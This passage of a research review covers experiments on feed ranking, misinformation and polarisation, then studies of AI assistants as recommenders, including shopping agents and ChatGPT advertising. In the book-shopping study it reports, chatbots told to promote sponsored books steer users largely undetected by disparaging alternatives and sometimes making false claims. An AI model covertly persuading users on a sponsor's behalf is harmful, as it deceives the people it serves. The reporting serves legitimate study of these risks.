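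The two starting groups might also differ in ways that affect the results. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were also slightly older and better educated. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences. They could not adjust for personality, and they acknowledge that people who want control over their feed might react differently when they lose it.

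None of this shows that X's algorithm makes people believe falsehoods. The survey measured priorities and judgments, such as whether the investigations into Trump were acceptable, and people can disagree about those without getting facts wrong. The researchers classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by accuracy. Seeing fewer posts from news outlets could leave people worse informed, but the researchers did not test that.

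### Do the experiments contradict each other?

The X and Meta experiments conflict less than the headlines suggest. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no measurable effect on political attitudes on X, Facebook or Instagram. The X experiment therefore supports that part of the Meta findings, without Meta's involvement. Both also found no change in affective polarisation. The X experiment also found that starting to use a ranked feed can change opinions, which the Meta experiments did not test.

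The follow mechanism may explain why a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram changed so little, since people still followed the accounts they had found through the ranked feed. It explains the 2026 removal study less well, because the researchers removed the posts from people's feeds. Either those sources had little influence, or they had already influenced people and three months without them was too short to reverse the effect. Researchers can't determine which explanation is right from an experiment that only removes content.

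The platforms also differ. X is more political than most social media, and its algorithm favoured one side during the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their results are specific to X in 2023 and depend partly on what the platform's owner wants. X's algorithm mainly affected people on one side of politics, which may not be true of an algorithm that promotes content from both sides.

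They also asked about different things. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side rarely change in a few weeks, but many people were still forming opinions about the Trump investigations in the summer of 2023. A survey that measures only long-held loyalties may therefore miss an effect on opinions about the news.

### How much can a null result rule out?

A null result means that any effect was too small for the study to detect. The smallest effect a study can detect depends on how many people took part and how much their feeds changed. Rizoiu notes that the change in the removal study was modest. A typical Facebook participant lost about three of 250 posts a day, or about 270 of more than 22,000 over three months.

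Heavy consumers lost far more, but there were fewer of them. If the sample resembled the general population, about 400 of the 16,000 participants would belong to the most exposed 2.5%, or 200 in each group. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about ten percentage points between the groups. Researchers can narrow that margin by accounting for people's earlier answers or by recruiting more heavy consumers. Even so, the results are much better evidence about typical users than about the people who see the most misinformation.

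Three months is also short compared with the years over which people form political views. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, listed this among the possible reasons for the null results, along with people's other sources of information. But duration can't be the whole explanation, because seven weeks were enough to change X users' opinions, and three months without reshares reduced users' news knowledge.

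Observational research covers other periods and platforms. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined surveys with records of people's online activity in two datasets, one on the 2020 election and one on the COVID-19 pandemic. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. This makes it less likely that the Meta results are peculiar to one election or one company. But without random assignment, other differences in people's lives could hide an effect, and total use of a platform is weak evidence of the effect of its ranking.

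### The emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the chronological-feed experiment compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had temporarily changed. Around the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud on Facebook. Using a separate set of Facebook data, the researchers estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

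As a rough calculation, if the normal ranking would have shown people 3.4% untrustworthy content, a 24% cut would leave the 2.6% that participants saw. The chronological feed's 4.4% would then be a little under 30% above normal instead of 69%. The calculation probably overcorrects, since the experiment began almost six weeks before the election, and the two research teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

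The criticism weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking usually protects people from misinformation. It is less of a problem for the finding about attitudes, because the measures, if anything, widened the difference in exposure between the two groups, and their attitudes still did not diverge.

The emergency measures created the opposite problem for the 2026 removal study, because they left less misinformation for the researchers to remove. *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes one that reduced the circulation of posts from users who repeatedly shared claims that fact-checkers had rated false. That measure, which overlapped with what the experiment was testing, was withdrawn by Meta in December 2020 and briefly restored in January. A leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped to write, describes 12 of the 63 measures, but the full list is not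 public.

Guess and colleagues stand by their results, and had warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. There is also a dispute about how much they knew about Facebook's measures. According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not widely discussed the measures, although Facebook had announced changes publicly. Meta said it had been open about them.

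### Volunteers and company researchers

The participants were volunteers, who may differ from people who don't take part in research. Those in the chronological-feed experiment spent much more time on the platforms than the average user, so changing the feed affected more of what they saw, which probably made an effect easier to find. But people who distrust researchers and the media might be both less likely to volunteer and more likely to believe misinformation, in which case these experiments would underrepresent them.

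Meta's involvement is another concern. Rizoiu points out that 12 of the removal study's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees and that all the measurements came from Meta's own systems. However, the lead academics took no money from Meta and controlled the text. They also registered in advance what they would measure, which makes it hard to leave out an inconvenient result. Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission". The safeguards protect the results of the studies that took place, but they can't require Meta to allow another, and Jackson notes that there was no such partnership for the 2024 election.

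### Misinformation that nobody flagged

The removal study counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice. Anything they missed stayed in the feed and counted as trustworthy, so the low exposure figures cover only repeatedly flagged sources, not all false or misleading content.

Research on COVID-19 vaccines suggests that misleading material nobody has flagged can matter more than flagged misinformation. Tech Policy Press' *Reviewing new science on social media misinformation and partisan assortment* summarises a 2024 study in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand showed people vaccine headlines and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. Headlines with false information lowered that intention by 1.5 percentage points. The researchers then combined such effects with data on how many people had seen each story on Facebook.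 They estimated that unflagged misleading material had 46 times the total impact of flagged misinformation, according to Rizoiu.

Suppose a million people see a false story that lowers vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points, so 15,000 of them change their minds. An accurate but misleading story lowers intentions by only half a point, but 100 million people see it and 500,000 change their minds. Removing the false story would leave nearly all of the harm in place.

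The vaccine study measured intentions immediately after people read a headline, and the effect may fade. It still shows that false content can influence people, even though removing known sources of political misinformation in 2020 made no measurable difference. People may be easier to persuade about a new vaccine than about a presidential candidate they have known for years.

### Effects on what people post

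All of these experiments changed individuals' feeds and left the rest of the platform alone. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they therefore miss how ranking affects what people post. As people learn which messages ranking rewards, what is available for everyone to see gradually changes.

The removal study could not have detected a change in the supply of misinformation. It removed posts from the feeds of about 8,000 people, while Facebook had 231 million adult American accounts. A page that repeatedly published falsehoods would have lost less than one in 28,000 of its potential viewers and had no reason to change what it posted. If Meta had removed the same posts for everyone, the page would have lost most of its audience. Its owners might then have given up, published more accurate stories or opened new accounts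 under other names, so the effect on supply could have been large or small.

Clementson explains how small effects on individual viewers could coexist with serious harm to public debate, but this argument is not evidence that such harm has occurred. To measure it, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities at once or study a change that a platform makes for everyone. Germano and colleagues took the second approach, studying Facebook's 2018 update, and found signs of greater polarisation, but their surveys included no questions about false claims.

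Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and without new verdicts there is no current list of repeat offenders to remove. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say that their intervention is no longer possible in the United States and that exposure to falsehoods could rise considerably. The low exposure they measured in 2020 may therefore not describe Facebook and Instagram today.

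## Do AI assistants that recommend products and content bring the same harms?

Many people now ask an AI assistant what to buy, watch or read. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. These assistants run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text how to interpret requests and write replies. A language model can act as a recommender in three ways:

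- **Reordering:** another system gathers the candidates, and the language model ranks them again by following written instructions.
- **Answering:** a shopper describes a need, and the model picks a few products and describes them.
- **Buying:** the model works as an agent that compares offers and places the order itself.

Each gives companies and sellers openings to steer the result:

| Source of steering | Reordering | Answering | Buying |
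|---|---|---|---|
| Paid placement | Sponsored items join the candidates | The model has instructions to promote them | Sponsored items fill the places agents tend to choose |
| The operator's own shop | Instructions favour its products | The model searches its catalogue first | The agent orders there by default |
| Training data | Familiar names rank higher | The model mentions familiar brands | The agent picks familiar brands |
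| Sellers' writing | Titles aim to please the model | The model repeats sellers' claims | Descriptions aim to win the agent's choice |

These are possibilities, and researchers have tested only some of them.

### Reordering YouTube's suggestions

In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had language models reorder lists of 30 YouTube suggestions based on real viewing histories from 2021 and 2022. In each of 9,848 sessions from 97 American adults, the model received summaries of the last ten videos the person had watched and of the 30 candidates.

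The researchers tested three models with two sets of instructions. In the plain version, they asked only for a ranking that suited the person's recent viewing. In the constrained version, they also asked the model to broaden the range of topics and political views and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. The main results cover people with right-leaning viewing histories, because the data contained fewer left-leaning sessions and little problematic content from the left.

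| Chance that a problematic video ranks above another video | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's order | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Plain instructions | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Constrained instructions | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

A score of 0.5 means the ranking treats both kinds of video alike. With the plain instructions, two of the three models moved problematic videos up. Their share of the top five places, counting higher places more heavily, rose from 20% to 35%. All three models also favoured the viewer's own political side, although the instructions did not mention politics. The chance that a like-minded video outranked another rose from 0.50 to between 0.59 and 0.71.

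A simpler method that ranked videos by how closely their text resembled the viewing history raised the problematic score even more, to 0.68. The increase therefore seems to come from closely matching past viewing, which other software can also do.

The constrained instructions lowered all three models' problematic scores below YouTube's. They also reduced the advantage of like-minded videos, but the top results were no more politically varied than YouTube's. The models lost most of their gains in relevance, though their rankings still matched recent viewing at least as well as YouTube's did. A company can therefore get opposite results from the same model by changing a few sentences that users never see. This also means language models could be used to rank content by social benefit.

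It is unclear why GPT-5.6 Sol did not promote problematic videos under the plain instructions. When the researchers explicitly asked it to favour partisan videos, it refused 590 of 600 requests, so restrictions that OpenAI built into the model may be part of the reason.

Nobody watched videos from the reordered lists, so the study measures possible exposure, not its effects. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the videos, and human judges agreed with only 62% of its "problematic" labels. In addition, a video can be extreme without being false.

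### Biases that nobody intended

A language model can distort recommendations even if nobody wants it to. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025), who work at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, offer hypotheses about the causes in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*.

One concern is the gap between what users reveal and what the system infers. A user who searches for "books for teenagers" reveals an age range but not the reader's gender. The system may keep the age range, get it wrong or ignore it, and it may also guess the gender. Herlihy and colleagues suggest that a wrong guess can cause harm when the results depend too heavily on it. They expect other harms when a request fits poorly with the designer's aims or with assumptions the model learned in training, and they warn that well-meant safeguards can also cause harm.

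Earlier studies report that language models can favour items at certain positions in a list and items that their training text mentions often. They may also rank machine-written text above human writing. In a shop, these biases could help famous brands and machine-written health books like those now on Amazon, but this is an inference from research in other settings.

### What do shopping agents choose?

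In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to find out what influences an agent's purchases. Each page showed eight products from one category, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four. They randomly changed the products' positions, labels, prices, ratings and review counts, then asked a model to buy one for a typical person.

They estimated a score U for each product and converted the scores into probabilities:

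chance of choosing product j = e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + … + e^(U₈))

Each feature raises or lowers the score. With GPT-4.1, for example, a "Sponsored" label subtracted 0.25 and a place in the top row added 1.05. The table shows how such changes would affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The table's last row combines the published estimates for the label and top-row placement.

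| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label and a move from the bottom row to the top | 25% | 20% | 11% |

The label alone made the agents slightly less likely to choose a product, much as it did the human shoppers in the study by Farronato and colleagues. But advertisers usually also pay for a better position, and with two of the models, the better position raised a product's chance of being chosen far more than the label lowered it. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

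The "Overall Pick" badge matters for self-preferencing because the platform decides which products get it. A platform that gave the badge to its own brands could probably win many orders from agents, although the experiment did not test this. The agents did not generally favor Amazon's brands, and in the stapler category they never chose the Amazon Basics product.

Sellers can influence buying agents too. Allouah and colleagues asked another model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a quarter produced large gains, including 23.6 points for a phone cover. The researchers did not test false claims, which a dishonest seller could also try.

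The exact figures probably don't describe today's agents. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. The study also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have chosen better than the agents.

### Do people notice when a chatbot is selling?

Early research on chatbots that promote products gave people very simple choices. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), people chatted with an assistant for about ten minutes about just two books. In early 2026, Salvi and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored"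 and assigned each participant to a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models.

| Shopping method | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
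| Chatbot told to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Random choice would have led about 20% of people to a sponsored book, so just listing those books first had little effect, even in a chat. The large increase came from telling the model to persuade. Only 22% of that group reported noticing any bias, and the drop after adding warnings and labels was small enough to be due to chance.

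The models sold the sponsored books partly by making the others less appealing. They attached caveats to other books or described them briefly and flatly, and both practices were more closely linked to the choice of a sponsored book than praise was. The models rarely made outright false claims, but they did so slightly more often about sponsored books.

This is strong evidence that a chatbot can change what people choose, but not that it leaves them worse off. When participants could swap their book for $1, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, about five percentage points fewer people in the three persuasion groups kept theirs. But sponsorship was assigned at random and the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites, so sponsored books were no worse than the others on average.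 Advertisers might pay most to promote high-margin products, which could harm shoppers more. The participants also spent none of their own money and shopped only once.

Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's question removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when those products were harmful. The test measured what the models recommended, not what people bought, and users who don't suspect bias may never make the request.

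### How advertising works in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), they appear only on the Free and Go plans, carry a "sponsored" label and are visually separate from the answer. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence answers and that advertisers can't read users' chats. It selects advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. During the test, it excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept advertisements away from subjects such as health and politics.

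OpenAI selects ChatGPT's advertisements with a system that runs separately from the one that writes the answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The advertising system searches for advertisements that match the conversation, and a language model nominates candidates. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the process also includes an auction.

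ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. It operates in 89 countries and has attracted more than 100,000 advertisers so far, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026). By the end of August, it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Amazon's advertising brought in almost $20 billion in the third quarter alone.

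If ChatGPT's answers are as independent as OpenAI says, the 61% in the book experiment does not apply to them, because the experiment's chatbot promoted products within its answers. Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September, are more similar to that chatbot. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. The user should know who is paying, but in the book experiment that knowledge did not clearly reduce the chatbot's influence. It is not yet known whether Sponsored Agents are as persuasive as the experiment's chatbot.

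In September 2025, OpenAI also announced Instant Checkout, which lets users buy products inside ChatGPT, and a common standard for purchases by agents. If an assistant's operator earns a commission on each sale, it has the same reason as a marketplace to favour expensive products. Other companies' assistants may handle advertising and purchases differently.

### Could advertising change the answers themselves?

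Critics worry that the separation between advertisements and answers will not last. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model that its maker had trained to earn advertising revenue. This concern about the future is not evidence that ChatGPT's answers have changed. Outsiders would find such a change hard to detect because they can't see the model's instructions, training or logs.

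Researchers are designing systems that would put advertisements in AI assistants' answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes one and requires that the advertisements not deceive users. But it defines social welfare as the combined gains of advertisers and the platform, so a system could score well on that measure even if it left users worse off.

*LERA* (2026) describes an auction that combines a language model's estimates of relevance with advertisers' bids. As a simplified example, suppose a system multiplies the two. A product with a relevance of 0.9 and a bid of €1 scores 0.9, while one with a relevance of 0.6 and a bid of €2 scores 1.2 and wins. The relevance estimates are correct, but the user still sees the less suitable product first, as in the shop that ranked by expected revenue.

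An assistant could also steer people through the questions it asks. Suppose a shopper wants comfortable, cheap headphones, and a sponsor sells the pair with the best noise cancelling. An assistant that asks only about noise could then honestly recommend the sponsor's pair as the best match for the shopper's answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this idea on simulated shoppers, so it remains unknown how well it would work on people.

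## Which redesigned rankings have worked in tests?

Researchers have tested redesigned rankings on search engines, on social media and, much less often, in shops. The clearest success against misinformation was in search, where moving unreliable sites down the page halved the clicks on them. Experiments on social media feeds have made people slightly less hostile towards political opponents, usually with little loss of engagement, but most did not measure belief in false claims.

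### Moving unreliable sites down the page

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that handles nearly 100 million queries a day, worked with academic researchers to compare several responses to misinformation. Their experiment covered more than 463,000 pages of search results in six languages and ten countries. The searches were about Russia or Ukraine, and every page included a link to a Russian state-affiliated outlet with a record of publishing false information.

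DuckDuckGo randomly showed people either the ordinary page or one of nine altered versions. Two versions lowered each misinformation site's rank by a random number that averaged 8 in the strong version and 6 in the weak one. Six versions added an information panel with a Wikipedia quotation that either contradicted Russian claims about the invasion or warned of heavy censorship in Russian media. The last version added a row of related news headlines.

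On the ordinary page, people clicked on a misinformation site 5.84% of the time. Strong demotion cut this to 2.90%, or about 294 fewer clicks for every 10,000 pages, and weak demotion cut it by nearly 30%. None of the panels had a significant effect on these clicks, and fewer than three in 1,000 people followed a panel's link to Wikipedia. The row of headlines increased clicks on news by 40% but didn't significantly reduce clicks on misinformation. (The researchers had to estimate part of the 40%, because a fault lost the first four weeks of data on the headlines.)

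Demoting misinformation sites is effective because people rarely look far down a page of results. Users chose one of the top three results 62% of the time, and each step down in rank was associated with 26% lower odds of clicking on a misinformation site.

Demoting results seems to have reduced engagement only slightly, if at all. People who saw the demoted results were not significantly more likely to leave without clicking on anything, so most of them apparently found another result to read. But DuckDuckGo keeps no search histories, so the researchers couldn't check whether the same people came back, and they did not report any effect on advertising income.

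The experiment measured clicks rather than beliefs. Someone could learn from a panel without clicking on anything, and the Facebook experiment that removed untrustworthy sources showed that reducing exposure doesn't necessarily change what people believe. It also helped that the researchers could list the outlets in advance. That would be harder for a search engine to do on a subject such as vaccines, where false claims come from many small sites.

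### Two rankings based on who approves

A platform can also rank posts by who likes them, without deciding which are true. Bridging-based ranking favours content approved by people who usually disagree, and X uses a form of it to choose which Community Notes to display. But people can agree on something false. Intelligence-based ranking instead favours posts likely to make a group's combined judgement more accurate, even if its members still disagree.

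Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, compared both with engagement ranking on a miniature social network:

1. They asked 497 Americans to upvote, downvote or pass on 72 short posts, 12 on each of six topics. Three topics were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. The others were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity.
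2. They used these votes to rank the posts in different ways.
3. They asked 995 new participants how strongly they believed each of the six statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then read the three top-ranked posts on the topic and answered again.

Participants saw posts chosen by one of five methods. One method chose posts at random. Plain engagement ranking picked the posts with the most upvotes and downvotes combined, and personalised engagement ranking picked those with the most upvotes from the participant's own political side.

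The bridging algorithm counts each post's upvotes from liberals and from conservatives and puts the post with the most evenly balanced totals first. Every reader gets the same posts.

The intelligence algorithm ranks posts differently for liberals and conservatives. For a liberal, it adds a post's upvotes from conservatives to its passes from liberals and puts the highest total first. For a conservative, it adds upvotes from liberals to passes from conservatives. The aim is to find posts that the reader's own side overlooks and the other side values, since these may contain inconvenient facts, but the algorithm doesn't check whether a post is accurate.

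In this invented example, 100 liberals and 100 conservatives have voted on three posts, and the reader is a liberal.

| | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals: upvotes / passes / downvotes | 80 / 10 / 10 | 45 / 15 / 40 | 20 / 50 / 30 |
| Conservatives: upvotes / passes / downvotes | 10 / 10 / 80 | 45 / 15 / 40 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| Plain engagement score | **180** | 170 | 130 |
| Personalised engagement score | **80** | 45 | 20 |
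| Bridging: ratio of upvotes | 8 to 1 | **1 to 1** | 3 to 1 |
| Intelligence score | 20 | 60 | **110** |

Both engagement rankings put post A first, although conservatives hate it. Bridging puts B first and intelligence ranking puts C first.

### Did people's judgements improve?

To compare the methods, Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 random groups of 100 people from each set of participants and calculated how much each group's errors on the three forecasts had changed. The table gives the chance that a group with intelligence ranking did better than a group with another method, so 50% would be a tie.

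| Intelligence ranking compared with | Accuracy of the group's average | Average accuracy of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Plain engagement | 17% | 25% |

Intelligence ranking did better than three of the alternatives but clearly worse than non-personalised engagement ranking. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* quotes Burton as saying that it improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking, but this is true only of personalised engagement ranking.

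Bridging did less well at its intended task of increasing agreement. On the matters of opinion, it had a 65% chance of producing more agreement than personalised engagement ranking, but only a 33% to 38% chance of doing better than each of the other methods. Three posts picked at random usually produced more agreement than three picked for balanced approval.

The most consistent finding is that showing people what their own side likes led to less agreement and less accurate forecasts than any other method. The 2026 version of the paper reaches the same conclusion and again reports only partial support for the two alternatives.

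Even this finding is tentative. Each method had only about 200 participants, so the 10,000 groups overlapped heavily, and the percentages don't show how large the differences were or whether new participants would behave the same way. With only three forecasts, a method could look intelligent because it happened to favour the side that turned out to be right. The effects also varied widely by topic, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026). The posts were arguments about future events and opinions, so the study does not show that either ranking protects people from false claims.

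Personalised engagement ranking was also the most popular method. Its posts received the most upvotes and the fewest downvotes, and participants rated them the most insightful. A platform that stopped using it would probably get fewer likes. The study can't show whether the platform would also lose users, because participants had signed up to read 18 posts and couldn't switch to another feed.

### Fewer hostile posts on X

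The next three experiments tested whether a different feed can reduce affective polarisation. This harm is separate from false belief, because someone can dislike the other party less and still believe that it stole an election.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder X's "For You" feed during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model picked out the political posts and checked them for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased judgements of politicised facts. The software flagged posts that expressed at least four of the eight.

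About 11% of the posts participants saw before the change met this standard. For the next seven days, the extension moved flagged posts far down some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. The 1,256 people who completed the study included control groups whose feeds stayed the same.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91% | +23% |
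| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The nearly opposite results make it more likely that the posts themselves caused the change. But the effect on warmth is small, and for the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the margin of error runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The emotional effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

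Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts instead of 4.96% and reposted 0.46% instead of 0.74%, but the experiment was too small to distinguish these differences from chance. If they were real, likes fell by about 16% and reposts by about 38%, which a platform would certainly notice.

### Turning down the loudest users on Bluesky

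In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady and colleagues ran an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build entire feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election: a chronological feed, an engagement ranking modelled on those of large platforms, or a "diversified extremity" ranking meant to reduce the influence of extreme users.

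The engagement ranking showed people more toxic posts and more moral outrage than the chronological feed did. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that it showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a post-election increase of 57.3% for political posts alone.

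People with the engagement feed also overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party. Surprisingly, they underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts. Brady suggests that users may have seen the arguments such posts provoke and concluded that nobody approved of the posts.

The diversified ranking reduced toxicity and outrage compared with the engagement ranking, and gave people a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. People with the engagement ranking did not post, like or share significantly more or less than people with the other rankings.

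It is less clear why the diversified ranking worked. Kellogg Insight describes a method that did not assess content and only gave less prominence to the accounts that engagement rankings amplify most. According to Northwestern University, the algorithm also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If Northwestern's description is right, part of the fall in toxicity is what the researchers designed the algorithm to produce. A platform that wants to avoid judging what people write would need to know which description is correct.

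Bluesky's users lean left, and people who have already quit a larger platform may be unusually receptive to a calmer feed. Users who enjoy a feed more also don't necessarily spend more time on it or earn the platform more money. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that people will find a feed boring without its angriest posts.

### Five rankings for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the longest of these experiments in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They tested five rankings, three chosen through a competition among researchers and two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these rankings to people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. The final sample had 9,386 users, of whom 2,729 kept their normal feeds.

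| Ranking | How it works | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that software rates as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, personal attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
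| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts posts from 95 credible news sources with varied political views | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. In the United States, this gap has been growing by around 0.6 degrees a year, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth.

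All five estimates were in the same direction, but the experiment could not establish which ranking was best. Only the version that moved toxic posts down as well as constructive posts up had a significant effect, but the difference between it and the version that only moved constructive posts up could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that moving toxic posts down matters more than moving constructive ones up.

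The measure closest to misinformation was a test of news knowledge. None of the rankings significantly improved scores on it, not even Add News, which was meant to keep people better informed by putting more reliable news in their feeds.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that engagement changed differently on each platform. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, though one ranking, Diverse Approval, significantly reduced time there. The researchers say they don't know why the platforms differed.

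People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The fall was largest with Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064), possibly because these two added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, sometimes in place of posts they valued. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the more promising design on this evidence, because it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience.

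Stray and colleagues argue that a platform could achieve more than their extension did. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Changing the ranking for everyone might also affect what writers and politicians post, though experiments on individual feeds can't test this.

Experiments with Meta in 2020 found no effect on polarisation from chronological feeds or from fewer like-minded sources. The newer designs did have an effect, perhaps because they specifically changed how hostile or constructive the posts were. The improvement is modest and concerns feelings about political parties.

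### When the algorithm learns from the remedy

Attempts to improve a recommender system can have the opposite of the intended effect because the system keeps learning in the meantime. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes such a case on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform tried to reduce late-night viewing with short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to bed.

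The change to the ranking was simple. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform calculated

score of a reminder video = usual score + b

for a randomly chosen 10% of users, where b was a fixed bonus. All other videos kept their usual scores. Once a user had been shown one reminder, the bonus ended for that user.

Late-night use went up by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%, compared with users who got no bonus. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues think this happened in three stages:

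1. Before the campaign, the system had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it had little chance to find out.
2. The bonus put a celebrity in front of these people, and some of them responded with interest.
3. The system learned from those responses and recommended more celebrity content, which kept people watching.

The increase is surprisingly large given that only about 18% of the users eligible for the bonus saw a reminder. The explanation fits the platform's records of what it recommended afterwards, but the random assignment proves only that the campaign raised use, so the explanation could still be wrong.

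The same thing could happen to a remedy for misinformation, although the study did not examine one. If a platform inserts videos that debunk a vaccine myth and viewers watch them to the end, the system might treat this as interest in vaccines and recommend more videos about them, including false ones. The YouTube audits suggest that this won't always happen, because debunking videos usually improved the recommendations there. A platform would still need to check what its system recommends in the weeks after a campaign, as well as whether people watched the campaign's videos.

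### Giving products the exposure they deserve

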